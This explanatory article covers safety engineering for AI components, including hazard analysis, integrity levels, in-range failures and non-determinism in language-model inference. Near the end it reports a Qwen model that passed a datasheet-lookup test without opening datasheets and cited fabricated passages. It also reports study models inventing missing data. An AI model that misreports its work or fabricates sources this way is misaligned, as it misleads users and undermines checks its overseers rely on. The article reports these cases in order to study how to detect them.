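# Safety engineering for non-deterministic AI: finding hazards and setting operating envelopes when outputs look normal

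## What do hazard analysis and fail-safe design assume, and what does AI change?

Safety engineering aims to keep dangerous systems, such as chemical plants, railways and aircraft, from harming people. It developed around machines whose parts wear out, jam or break. Engineers list how the parts can fail, trace what each failure would do to the machine, and set limits on quantities such as temperature and speed. When a measurement crosses a limit, protective equipment shuts the machine down.

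Many newer systems contain a learned component, which gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training program tunes until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. Such a component can be badly wrong without crossing any limit. For example, a network that estimates distance from pictures may return 60 metres, an ordinary distance, when the true distance is 30. An output that passes every fixed check while the system is in a hazardous state or heading for one is called an in-range failure.

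Some AI systems are non-deterministic some of the time, meaning that the same input can give different outputs. Repeatable networks produce in-range failures too, so non-determinism explains these failures poorly, though it is a common explanation. Focusing on it also draws attention away from how learned components violate the assumptions of the older methods.

In a driverless vehicle, a network might estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle from each camera picture, and the braking software would act on that estimate. In this example, with illustrative figures, fixed checks reject any estimate outside 0 to 200 metres and any that changes faster than 60 metres per second. The vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 33 metres to stop. The network returns twice the true distance to an unusually shaped trailer ahead.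 When the trailer is 30 metres away, the estimate is 60 metres and shrinking at 40 metres per second, so it passes both checks even though the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

### The basic terms

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety equipment that relies on electronics or software. The commission's basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) defines safety as the absence of unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health, and functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same danger, but it doesn't count as functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input.

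A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to harm under certain conditions in its surroundings. For the vehicle, travelling at 20 metres per second with 30 metres of clear road is a hazard, and harm follows if the trailer stays where it is. Usage varies between industries. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*, following the process-industry standard IEC 61511, defines a hazard as a potential source of damage, which would make the tank of chlorine itself the hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, uses the word for system states that precede an accident (AUC is a common benchmark score). This second sense suits software better because engineers can design a system to stay out of a hazardous state or recover from it, whereas a source of danger such as a moving car is always present.

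A failure occurs when a part, or the whole system, stops doing what it should. Random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint, come from wear and chance. Systematic failures come from a mistake in the specification, design or manufacture, and recur whenever the same conditions recur. A system can also enter a hazardous state without any failure, when every part works as designed but the combination is dangerous.

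A safety function brings about or maintains a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without harm. IEC's guide gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Hazard analysis might show that a brake must act before the cover has lifted more than 5 millimetres, and that the blade must stop within one second. Those two requirements make up the safety function, and the stopped blade is the safe state. A separate risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, based on how severe the injury could be (a bruise or an amputated hand) and how often people lift the cover.

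In fail-safe design, a failure leads to the safe state. For example, if a spring applies a blade's brake and an electric current holds it off, the brake will stop the blade when the power fails. Electronics seldom fail so predictably in one direction. The definitions part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) allows fail-safe principles where they apply but does not explicitly build on the concept.

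Engineers also define an operating envelope, the region in which they consider operation safe. It has three kinds of limits. Some apply to conditions outside the system, such as weather, place and speed; for automated vehicles, these form the operational design domain (ODD). Others apply to outputs, such as the 200-metre ceiling on the distance estimate, and a range check tests outputs against these fixed limits. The third kind applies to the state of the system, such as the requirement that the vehicle keep a gap longer than its stopping distance. In the trailer example, the weather is fine and the outputs are in range, but the vehicle has left its envelope because the gap is too short. Its own software cannot detect this because its only measure of the gap is the camera's estimate.

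### Three methods for finding hazards

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a system's parts. An analyst lists every way each part can fail, then traces each failure's effect on neighbouring parts and on the whole system. Many versions also score how severe the effect is, how often the failure is likely to occur and how likely someone is to notice it in time. For the vehicle's camera, the list might include no picture, a frozen picture, a late picture and a dirty lens. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods for years because an early calculation gave a mission such a low probability of success that it discouraged further numerical work until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

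In fault tree analysis, a deductive method, the analyst puts one unwanted event at the top and works down to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. These events are joined by OR gates, which need any one of their inputs to occur, and AND gates, which need all of them. If the vehicle has a radar as well as the camera, the top event "no braking for an obstacle" happens when the brakes fail, or when the camera and radar both miss the obstacle. The smallest combinations sufficient to cause it, called minimal cut sets, are therefore {brakes} and {camera, radar}. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ for the brakes and 10⁻³ for each sensor, the top event has a probability of about 10⁻⁵ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³), or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the sensor probabilities is valid only if the sensors fail independently, and rain heavy enough to defeat both would break that assumption. The nuclear industry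 took up probabilistic analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook*, published in 1981, became the leading guide to fault tree analysis.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry and depends on a team who know the plant. They divide it into sections and combine each quantity that matters in a section, such as flow, with a fixed list of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, other than. "More flow" is a deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes, its consequences and the safeguards already in place. For the vehicle, "more distance" is an estimate that exceeds the true distance, so the team can easily enter the in-range failure on the worksheet. They get stuck on its causes, because nobody can list the pictures that would make the network overestimate.

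### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how rarely they may fail dangerously. Each level is ten times as demanding as the one below. The standard limits the probability of failure when called on for functions that have to act once a year or less, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for those that act more often or continuously.

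| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

IEC's guide puts the blade guard at SIL 2. If operators lift the cover every day, the right-hand column applies, and the guard must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. The vehicle uses its distance estimate constantly, so a braking function that relied on it would fall in the same column. Car makers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of the standard with its own grades.

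The bottom row also gives the lowest failure targets that IEC's 2010 standard sets for any single safety system, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. IEC chose these limits because they represent what relatively complex systems can achieve, though simple systems may do better.

### What the methods take for granted

Hazard analysis and fail-safe design rest on assumptions that engineers rarely had to spell out when the parts were valves and relays. One is that a specification exists, because a part fails when it departs from what it was specified to do. For a learned component, the specification is its set of training examples, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US advisory body on science and engineering. Nobody can collect an example for every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. Engineers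 must assume that outputs vary smoothly between the examples, so that a picture lying between two training pictures gets an output between their labels, but some learning algorithms have difficulty meeting that condition. The report also describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear, a rule that may fit the training examples very well. The assumption that a specification exists fails only for the learned component. Engineers cannot define an obstacle in terms of pixels, but they can still specify the vehicle, for instance by requiring that no estimate exceed the true distance by more than a tenth.

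Even before AI, it was doubtful that anyone could list all of a system's failure modes. The IEC concedes in its guide that most electronic and programmable systems are too complex for engineers to determine every failure mode or test all behaviour in practice. It treats "low complexity" systems as a special case, in which each component has well-defined failure modes and engineers can work out completely what happens under a fault. Its example is a few limit switches that cut the power to a motor through relays. A neural network is at the other extreme, and its weights do not fail one by one in ways that an FMEA row could describe. An analyst can still make a short, useful list of the ways the output might be wrong (missing, late, frozen, too long, too short), but the list of circumstances that could cause each error is endless. Newer methods try to get round this, among them system-theoretic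 process analysis (STPA), which starts from dangerous commands instead of failed parts.

Engineers who put figures in a fault tree assume that random failures have measurable rates. This still holds for the chips that run the network, since a manufacturer can estimate the rate from many identical chips. The network's own errors, however, are systematic. IEC acknowledges in the 2010 standard that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", and allows engineers to claim the target rate for a function once they have met all the standard's requirements. Civil aviation separates hardware from software more strictly. Numerical safety targets there apply only to hardware, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Software gets a development assurance level, a grade for how rigorous the development process must be.

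Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center as a contractor, then gives a network a failure probability all the same. Let P(x) be the probability that input x turns up in service, and let e(x) be 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then, adding over all inputs,

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x).

The errors e(x) are fixed, so all the randomness in this formula comes from P(x), which describes the world. The rate therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings, and it will change if the vehicle moves to a city with different traffic, even though the network's weights stay the same.

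Pai's worked example is an aircraft system that warns the crew about "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. The safety assessment lets the learned component miss a sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The component takes 12 pictures on the approach and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least 6 of them. Under these rules, the network could miss the sign in about 12 per cent of pictures and still meet the target; Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent. Such a high miss rate is acceptable because the calculation treats the 12 pictures as independent trials. If a network that missed a sign once missed it in all 12 pictures, the probability of missing the sign would be 10 per cent, 500 times the target. Pai defends the independence assumption, but one would expect it to be weakest for systematic errors on a run of nearly identical pictures.

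Designers also assume that they can remove design faults once they find them. A programmer who learns of a fault in ordinary software finds the lines responsible, corrects them and tests again, and the assurance levels in aviation exist to make this process thorough. A neural network has no such lines to correct, so engineers retrain it with more examples of whatever it got wrong, and the new weights can also alter its behaviour on other inputs. The National Academies state that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. This is partly because training lowers the overall error rate by accepting more mistakes in rare situations in exchange for fewer in common ones, and many dangerous situations on the road are rare. This may be the most serious assumption to lose, because conventional practice has no way to count systematic faults and so deals with them largely by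 preventing and removing them. Newer standards on AI need some substitute for this approach.

Protective equipment can respond only to failures that it detects. Engineers measure this ability as diagnostic coverage, the share of all dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. Conventional designs have gaps too. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, describes a shutdown system with a self-checking second switch-off that can tolerate certain failures of an output card but not a failure of the input card. Its designers can identify that gap and fit a more reliable card. In the vehicle, checks for a missing, frozen or out-of-range estimate still work, but none of them catches the doubled distance. Diagnostic coverage for such errors has no usable value, because nobody can count all the dangerous ones. Some designs add a novelty detector, software that flags inputs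 unlike the training data. The National Academies warn that it will also miss some unfamiliar inputs, because a network learns to represent only the features that its training task required, and an object that is new in some other respect can look familiar.

The next assumption is that the configuration stays fixed. A network with frozen weights satisfies this as well as a relay does. But a vehicle on public roads will meet things that its training data lacked, so the National Academies treat a continuing loop of finding novelties, collecting data on them and retraining as a requirement for such systems. Every retraining produces a new component, and test results for the old one no longer strictly apply. How badly this breaks the assumption depends on how often the maker retrains and how many tests it repeats each time.

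Fail-safe design also assumes that designers know the safe state. For the blade, it is standstill. A vehicle can stop too, but stopping in the middle lane of a motorway may be more dangerous than driving on, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. A hand-written program would face the same difficulties. Learning adds the problem that a failure with in-range outputs does not trigger a shutdown. It also makes a simple choice between running and stopping too crude. If a vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies recommend that the vehicle slow down and move closer to get a better view, and keep a wide margin if the object might move. Unlike a limit switch, the network must then output a reliable measure of its own uncertainty with each estimate.

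### Four meanings of "non-deterministic"

So far in this account, the only sources of chance have been the hardware and the road. People who call AI non-deterministic may mean any of four things, and each affects safety differently.

The most familiar source of non-determinism is deliberate sampling. A language model, the type of network behind chatbots, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the surrounding software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely one. Engineers can make the random draw repeatable by fixing its starting value, or seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, that lets users set a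 seed for each request. The distance network in the vehicle does not use random sampling.

At temperature zero, a model should give the same text every time it receives the same request, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) measured this numerical variation by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 began to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

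Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model can answer the same prompt differently mainly because the load on the server varies. The server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and its arithmetic routines split up their sums differently for large and small batches. This can change the results because computers keep numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A tiny numerical difference can then change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, and all the later text builds on that token. The usual explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip work in parallel and may finish in any order, but the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives an identical result each time on such a chip.

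When the researchers switched to routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The new routines were slower. In a timing test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42, a slowdown of 61.5 per cent. Twelve days later, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent with its own version. Besides server load, the number and version of the graphics chips can change a model's answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is worst in reasoning models, which generate long intermediate steps before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can grow until it affects accuracy.

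The Feynman experiment used one prompt, and both versions of the birthplace are true, so by itself it doesn't show how dangerous such variation is. It also doesn't apply directly to the vehicle. If a camera network processes one picture at a time on a computer with no other users, the cause Thinking Machines Lab identified should be absent, though a new chip or software library could still change the results slightly.

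People also loosely call a network non-deterministic when nobody can foresee its response to a small change in the input, though "sensitive" would be a better word. The network always returns the same output for the same picture, but it may return a very different one after someone puts a few stickers on the object. The National Academies found that researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70 per cent on RobustBench, a public test of resistance to small deliberate changes in pictures. Researchers can mathematically prove resistance to some narrow classes of change, but the methods do not scale to large networks. The difference between sensitivity and true non-determinism matters little in practice for a vehicle, since its camera hardly ever records exactly the same picture twice.

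Lastly, the same input may get a different output because the component has changed, through retraining or a supplier's update. Older software has this problem too. Kroll and colleagues cite the badly formatted data update to a security tool in 2024 that halted computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. An update that made a distance network slightly worse at judging trailers would be harder to notice, because it wouldn't halt anything.

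### The objection that none of this is new

A trained network that no longer learns is a fixed mathematical function. Pai therefore calls it deterministic, meaning that the same input will always produce the same response, right or wrong. Numerical variation doesn't contradict this, because it comes from the hardware and software that evaluate the function.

Kroll and colleagues go further and deny that unpredictable behaviour sets AI apart. They argue that people should expect unexpected behaviour from any complex system they understand poorly, and that it is not evidence of something inherently new. They cite cases from conventional engineering. On a space shuttle mission, a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, and each control module then interpreted the sensors differently. Intel sold processors with a fault in their division arithmetic. Other processors leaked data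 through speculative execution, a technique for speeding up programs, although every part operated as designed. Kroll and colleagues reject the belief that AI is so alien that safety engineering must start again from nothing, and the related habit of treating a model's benchmark score as proof that the system around it is safe.

They make a good case that surprising failures are not new to AI, and the concession in IEC's guide about unlisted failure modes supports them. Their examples are weaker evidence that a learned component is just one more piece of complex software. The division fault violated a specification everyone shares, arithmetic, and Kroll and colleagues themselves remark that complete testing would have revealed it. No comparable specification gives the correct distance to the trailer for every possible picture, and no engineer can correct the doubled distance while leaving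 everything else in the network alone. The shuttle's diode is the closer parallel, as few analysts would have written "becomes a capacitor" on an FMEA sheet. AI takes away the written specification and the ability to repair one fault in isolation, both of which engineers had relied on to keep such surprises rare.

In-range failures can occur even in a deterministic system. If the vehicle's weights were frozen and every source of numerical variation removed, the network would still return 60 metres for a trailer at 30 metres each time it received that image. Repeatability helps a little, because an engineer with the recording can replay it and reproduce the error.

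Non-determinism removes that help and makes a passed test weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that the 8 texts in 1,000 that diverged at token 103 had contained a dangerous instruction. A single test would pass 99.2 per cent of the time, and ten in a row would all pass about 92 per cent of the time. A tester would have to repeat the same request 373 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. That figure assumes independent runs. If the variation comes from the load on the server, a tester who does all 373 runs at a quiet hour may never see the fault.

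## How can every output be in range while the system is unsafe?

An output can be in range and still be unsafe to act on, because safety depends on the state of the system and its surroundings at that moment, which a range check does not measure. For example, an estimate that the road ahead is clear for 45 metres is dangerous if a trailer is 28 metres away, but it passes the check just as it would if the road were clear.

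Suppose the driverless vehicle is now in town, travelling at 15 metres per second. The brakes take effect half a second after a new estimate, then slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second squared. It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres during the delay and 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres while braking, so it needs 30 metres to stop. The software starts braking when the estimated distance falls to 30 metres, and the range check accepts any estimate from 0 to 120 metres. When the trailer is 28 metres away, the network estimates 45 metres. The estimate passes the check and the software calculates 15 metres to spare, although the vehicle is already 2 metres past the last point at which it could have stopped in time.

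If the network overstates every distance by the same ratio, 45 to 28, the estimate reaches 30 metres when the trailer is 18.7 metres away. The delay uses up 7.5 metres and leaves 11.2 for braking. The impact speed is √(15² − 2 × 5 × 11.2), or about 10.6 metres per second (38 kilometres per hour). The brakes and the braking software work as designed, and a recording of the estimates would look much like one from an ordinary approach to an obstacle.

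In that recording, the estimated distance falls by 24 metres per second before braking, although the vehicle is moving at only 15 metres per second. Some monitors compare successive outputs to find such discrepancies, but a trailer rolling towards the vehicle would produce the same figures. If the network instead added a constant 17 metres to every distance, its estimates would fall at exactly 15 metres per second, and these monitors would find no discrepancy. Braking would start when the trailer was actually 13 metres away, and the vehicle would hit it at 13 metres per second.

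Engineers cannot solve the problem by narrowing the range of accepted estimates. At this speed, the danger arises when the true distance is below 30 metres but the estimate is above 30 metres. A check that uses only the estimate would have to reject every estimate above 30 metres to exclude all such cases. A clear road also produces estimates above 30 metres, so the vehicle would brake whenever the road was clear.

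Limits on how far an output can move can also hold while a system gets worse at its task. A Lipschitz bound guarantees that if an input changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most L × ε, where L is a constant calculated from the network's weights. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, tested such bounds on programs that classify imagined movements from electrical brain signals. Under deliberately chosen disturbances of size 0.25, one network's accuracy fell by 25.7 per cent, yet the bound held for all nine people in the dataset.

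The bound was true but too loose to be useful. If a network scores "left hand" at 2.0 and "right hand" at 1.5, and the bound allows each score to move by 10, the decision can flip without violating the bound. As Bindra notes, a bound guarantees the decision only when it is small compared with the gap between the scores. The experiment is therefore evidence against loose bounds, not against mathematical proof in general. Even a tight bound would not help with the trailer, because it would show only that slightly different pictures also give about 45 metres.

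### What in-range failures do to the arithmetic

Conventional equipment has in-range failures too, and its engineers count them. Many instruments in process plants send their readings as a current, from 4 milliamps at the bottom of the scale to 20 at the top. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, recommends in NE 43 how these instruments should signal a failure. Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information* lists currents between 3.8 and 20.5 milliamps as measurements, and currents of 3.6 or less, or 21.0 or more, as fault signals. According to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), early fault signals allow control systems to limit the effects.

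For most faults, this works only if the instrument detects its own failure. Suppose a pressure sensor measures from 0 to 10 bar and the plant shuts down at 8 bar, which the sensor signals as 16.8 milliamps. If the pressure is 9 bar but the sensor has drifted and sends 13.6 milliamps, the controller reads a normal 6 bar and the plant keeps running.

Chalupa (2024), in *Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis*, assessed a pressure transmitter for the certification company exida. Chalupa defines a dangerous failure as one that shifts the output away from the shutdown point by more than 2 per cent of the scale but leaves it within the normal band, which is nearly the definition of an in-range failure. Chalupa estimates that automatic checks catch 470 dangerous failures per billion hours and miss 35, a diagnostic coverage of 93 per cent. The 470 include failures that push the current off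 the scale, where the controller can recognise them.

Range checks are useful on such hardware. *Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis* (Schulze and Aschenbrenner, 2025), an exida report on a transmitter for temperature probes and other sensors, puts coverage at 83 per cent, with 401 dangerous failures detected per billion hours and 82 missed. Of the 401, 183 count as detected only because the controller recognises currents outside the NE 43 band, so a simple test against fixed limits catches 38 per cent of all the device's dangerous failures.

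Coverage affects the safety integrity level that a function can reach. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, introduce the standard's simplified formulas for the average probability that a rarely used function will fail when called on. A common approximation for a single device is

average failure probability ≈ λ_DU × T ÷ 2,

where λ_DU is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T is the time between manual tests. A fault can arise at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

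A hypothetical device has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and is tested manually once a year, or every 8,760 hours. If its diagnostics detect 90 per cent of those failures, the undetected rate, λ_DU, is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the average failure probability is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, within the SIL 3 band. If they detect none, the device fails just as often, but the probability rises to 4.4 × 10⁻³, which reaches only SIL 2. Schulze and Aschenbrenner calculate 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ for their transmitter with yearly tests, using a fuller method that allows for repair time and imperfect tests. SIL 2 permits up to 10⁻² for the whole safety function, and they allocate 35 per cent of that to the transmitter.

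The vehicle uses its distance estimate continuously, so its hourly failure rate matters instead. If a plant needs the safety function so often that automatic checks cannot act in time, every dangerous failure counts. In Chalupa's figures, this raises the pressure transmitter's rate from 35 to 505 dangerous failures per billion hours, which again moves it from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 2 band.

For a learned component, losing only one level is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the yearly test finds every hidden fault. Even for the pressure transmitter, Chalupa expects a simple manual test to find only 43 per cent of them. A thorough test, which includes calibration at two points on the scale, finds 81 per cent. Checking two points is informative for a pressure sensor because its output varies steadily between them. A distance network, however, can be right about a thousand cars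 at 20 metres and at 100 metres and still be wrong about the trailer.

If no test includes such a trailer, T becomes the vehicle's service life. Over ten years, 10⁻⁶ undetected failures per hour give an average probability of failure on demand of 4.4 × 10⁻², which meets only SIL 1. The 10⁻⁶ rate is a guess for a network, because the network's error rate depends on which roads the vehicle uses.

### Why accuracy is not the same as safety

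Making the network more accurate does not necessarily make the system safe. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) defines a "hazard contribution mode" as a way in which a learned component's output can lead to a hazardous state. It judges an output against three boundaries: the limits within which the output counts as accurate, the requirement beyond which it counts as failed, and the safety threshold beyond which the system becomes hazardous. The safety threshold can be stricter than the other two, so an output can be accurate, or at least acceptable, and still cause harm.

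Suppose the vehicle's engineers call an estimate accurate if it is within 5 per cent of the true distance, and accept overestimates of up to 10 per cent. The software still brakes when the estimated distance is 30 metres, with no margin for error.

| Overestimate | Status of the estimate | True distance when braking starts | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accurate | 30.0 m | 0 |
| 4% | Accurate | 28.8 m | 3.4 m/s |
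| 8% | Inaccurate but acceptable | 27.8 m | 4.7 m/s |
| 61% | Failed | 18.7 m | 10.6 m/s |

Even small errors cause fast impacts because a braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last few metres. Engineers can prevent the collisions in the two middle rows by making the vehicle brake at an estimated 33 metres, which covers every overestimate that the requirement allows. They have to derive that figure from the stopping distance of the whole vehicle. Smith and colleagues likewise say that a component's safety threshold should come from the system's threshold. The margin does not prevent the collision in the last row, where the estimate violates the requirement and nothing detects the violation.

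Smith and colleagues also distinguish expected outputs, which fit what developers saw while validating the component, from unexpected ones, which emerge only in service. Combining this distinction with accuracy gives four modes: expected and accurate, expected with error, unexpected and accurate, and unexpected with error. Analysts would use these modes alongside FMEA, which leaves out hazardous outputs that are not failures. Smith and colleagues do not claim that their account is complete, and they do not cover interactions between components.

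Whether a mode is expected or unexpected depends on what the developers know, so checking the output cannot determine it. The distinction is more useful for choosing a remedy. Developers may be able to prevent expected modes with better training data and objectives, but Smith and colleagues expect unexpected ones to need detection and recovery during operation.

### How in-range failures arise

The 45-metre estimate is a wrong but plausible value. Smith and colleagues give an example from lane keeping, which they class as expected with error. Mounting a sensor, processing its images and merging data from several sensors each introduce some error. If developers ignore the combined effect, the network may place the lane boundary farther away than it is, so that a steering command meant to keep the vehicle in its lane steers it out of the lane.

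Training can encourage such errors. Many training objectives penalise a 3-metre error the same at 30 metres as at 100, whether the estimate is too long or too short. But an overestimate near the vehicle's stopping distance matters far more than other errors. A network can therefore improve its average score while getting worse at the only distances where a mistake leads to a crash.

An accurate value can also be hazardous if it describes the wrong thing. Smith and colleagues consider a lane-keeping network whose developers left temporary and removed lane markings out of its training data. On a road with removed markings, the network may locate the old line and measure its distance correctly, and the vehicle may then drift into the next lane. They class this output as expected and accurate, though it could be called an error if the engineers defined the task as finding the current line. Under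 either description, the output passes a range check because both lines are at ordinary distances.

Conventional instruments can fail like this too. If an impulse line, the narrow pipe that connects a transmitter to the process, gets blocked, a working transmitter can keep measuring the trapped fluid accurately while the pressure in the vessel rises. Chalupa's failure rates leave out these blockages, so users whose fluids clog the lines must add their own estimate.

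Other outputs would be right in a different situation. Smith and colleagues imagine an unmanned aircraft trained to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for each. Banking left is a legitimate way to avoid many collisions, but when two aircraft suddenly meet head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the unmanned aircraft banks left and the other pilot follows the rule, both aircraft turn toward the same side and may collide.

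No limit on the angle or speed of the turn would prevent this, because the same manoeuvre is safe in other encounters. Smith and colleagues class the turn as unexpected and accurate. "Accurate" here means only that the action earns the highest score, even though the score or the training encounters gave the rule too little weight.

A range check has nothing to test when an object detector misses an object. The detector returns a list of objects, and an empty list is a valid and very common output. In Smith and colleagues' example of an unexpected output with error, a network fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, and the vehicle does not brake. The network may have had a good average detection rate in testing, but an average can hide failures on a rare combination of clothing, background and light.

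Plant instruments use a scale that starts at 4 milliamps instead of 0, so zero pressure looks different from a cut wire. An object detector, however, returns the same empty list for an empty road and for a pedestrian it missed. A regular signal from the detector can confirm that the software is running, but not that it has found everything.

Some hazards build up from outputs that are individually acceptable. Suppose the vehicle is driving in the middle of a lane, with 0.9 metres to spare on each side, when the lane markings end. The software then tracks the vehicle's sideways position by adding up small movements, which a network estimates from successive pictures ten times a second. Each estimate is 2 centimetres too far to the right, so the steering corrects to the left. No sensible limit would reject a 2-centimetre movement, but after 45 estimates, or four and a half seconds, the vehicle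 reaches the left edge of its lane.

If the errors fell at random to the left and right, they would mostly cancel, and the typical deviation after 45 estimates would be only about 13 centimetres (2 × √45). In this example, a perfectly repeatable error is more dangerous than random variation of the same size.

An additional check gives no protection if it takes its data from the faulty component. For example, a program that compares the gap ahead with the stopping distance will raise no alarm if it relies on the camera's estimate of a 45-metre gap and the stopping distance is 30 metres. An engineer who reads the logs may even take the agreement between the two programs as confirmation that the estimate is correct.

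Chalupa warns of a similar problem in testing the pressure transmitter. A two-point calibration done with electrical instruments will not find a fault in the sensor, because the electrical signal replaces the sensor in the test. The rest of the transmitter can therefore pass while the sensor is broken.

### Generated text and code

Generated text has no upper and lower limits, so developers often check its form instead, such as whether an answer has the right layout or a program runs without an error message. A program that runs but calculates the wrong safety limit is equivalent to an in-range failure. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, measured how often this happened when language models wrote safety calculators for building sites. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to a model and using the result while inspecting little or none of the code.

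Uddin had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 150 requests in the voices of a safety manager, a foreman and a construction worker. In one, a hurried foreman asks whether a 15-foot trench needs a shield. Three lighter models each wrote a Python script for every request, 450 in total. Uddin ran all the scripts, then used Gemini 3.1 Pro again to judge whether their calculations followed the construction rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. For example, a script would fail if it used a safety factor of 2 for a scaffold where the rules require 4.

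| Model | Correct | Ran but wrong | Crashed | Wrong among scripts that ran (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66 | 36 | 48 | 35.3% (26.1–45.4) |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 62 | 80 | 8 | 56.3% (47.8–64.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 58 | 10 | 41.4% (33.2–50.1) |
| All three | 210 | 174 | 66 | 45.3% (40.3–50.4) |

When a script crashes, the user knows not to rely on it. Across the three models, 66 of the 240 unusable scripts (27.5 per cent) crashed. The share was 57 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and only 9 per cent for GPT-4o-Mini, although the two wrote correct scripts about equally often. Someone who chose a model by how often its scripts ran would have picked GPT-4o-Mini, which produced the most hidden errors.

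These rates are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4o-Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and all three were among their makers' lighter models. They also had only one attempt at each script. The overall interval is probably somewhat too narrow because it treats the 384 scripts that ran as independent, even though the models answered the same requests.

The grading has weaknesses too. Two software developers checked 90 of the scripts and agreed closely with the AI judge, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Uddin describes them as experienced in computational logic but mentions no expertise in construction safety, so all three graders might have misread the rules in the same way. Uddin also reports that models invented missing data in 65 per cent of scripts for the safety manager and 87 per cent for the worker. But the models had been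 told to fill in realistic values for anything missing, which covers assuming a soil type for the trench but not using the wrong safety factor. The worker's higher rate is also unsurprising, because Uddin designed the worker's requests to leave out essential figures.

A faulty process can also produce a correct answer, which is even harder to notice. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a service at the chipmaker Infineon that uses language models to look up values in datasheets for electronic components. A test compared each value with the datasheet. During development, a model from the Qwen family passed on every item without opening a datasheet, because a setting that enforced the answer format had blocked it from using its tools. It still gave the right values, presumably from its training data, and cited fabricated passages as their source.

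The same process could go wrong when a manufacturer revised a datasheet or an engineer asked about an unfamiliar part. The test examined only the values, so it could not reveal this. A person found the fault by reading a log of the model's tool calls. Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that flag an answer if the model never navigated the datasheet, or navigated it without searching the text or extracting a table.

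The rules raised no false alarms on 207 sound extractions and caught all 50 faults that Ye and Lin planted. But those faults withheld exactly the tools that the rules check for, so the rules were certain to catch them. Ye and Lin did not measure how often the rules catch a model that opens the datasheet, searches it and still returns the wrong value.

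## What have accidents and failed deployments shown?

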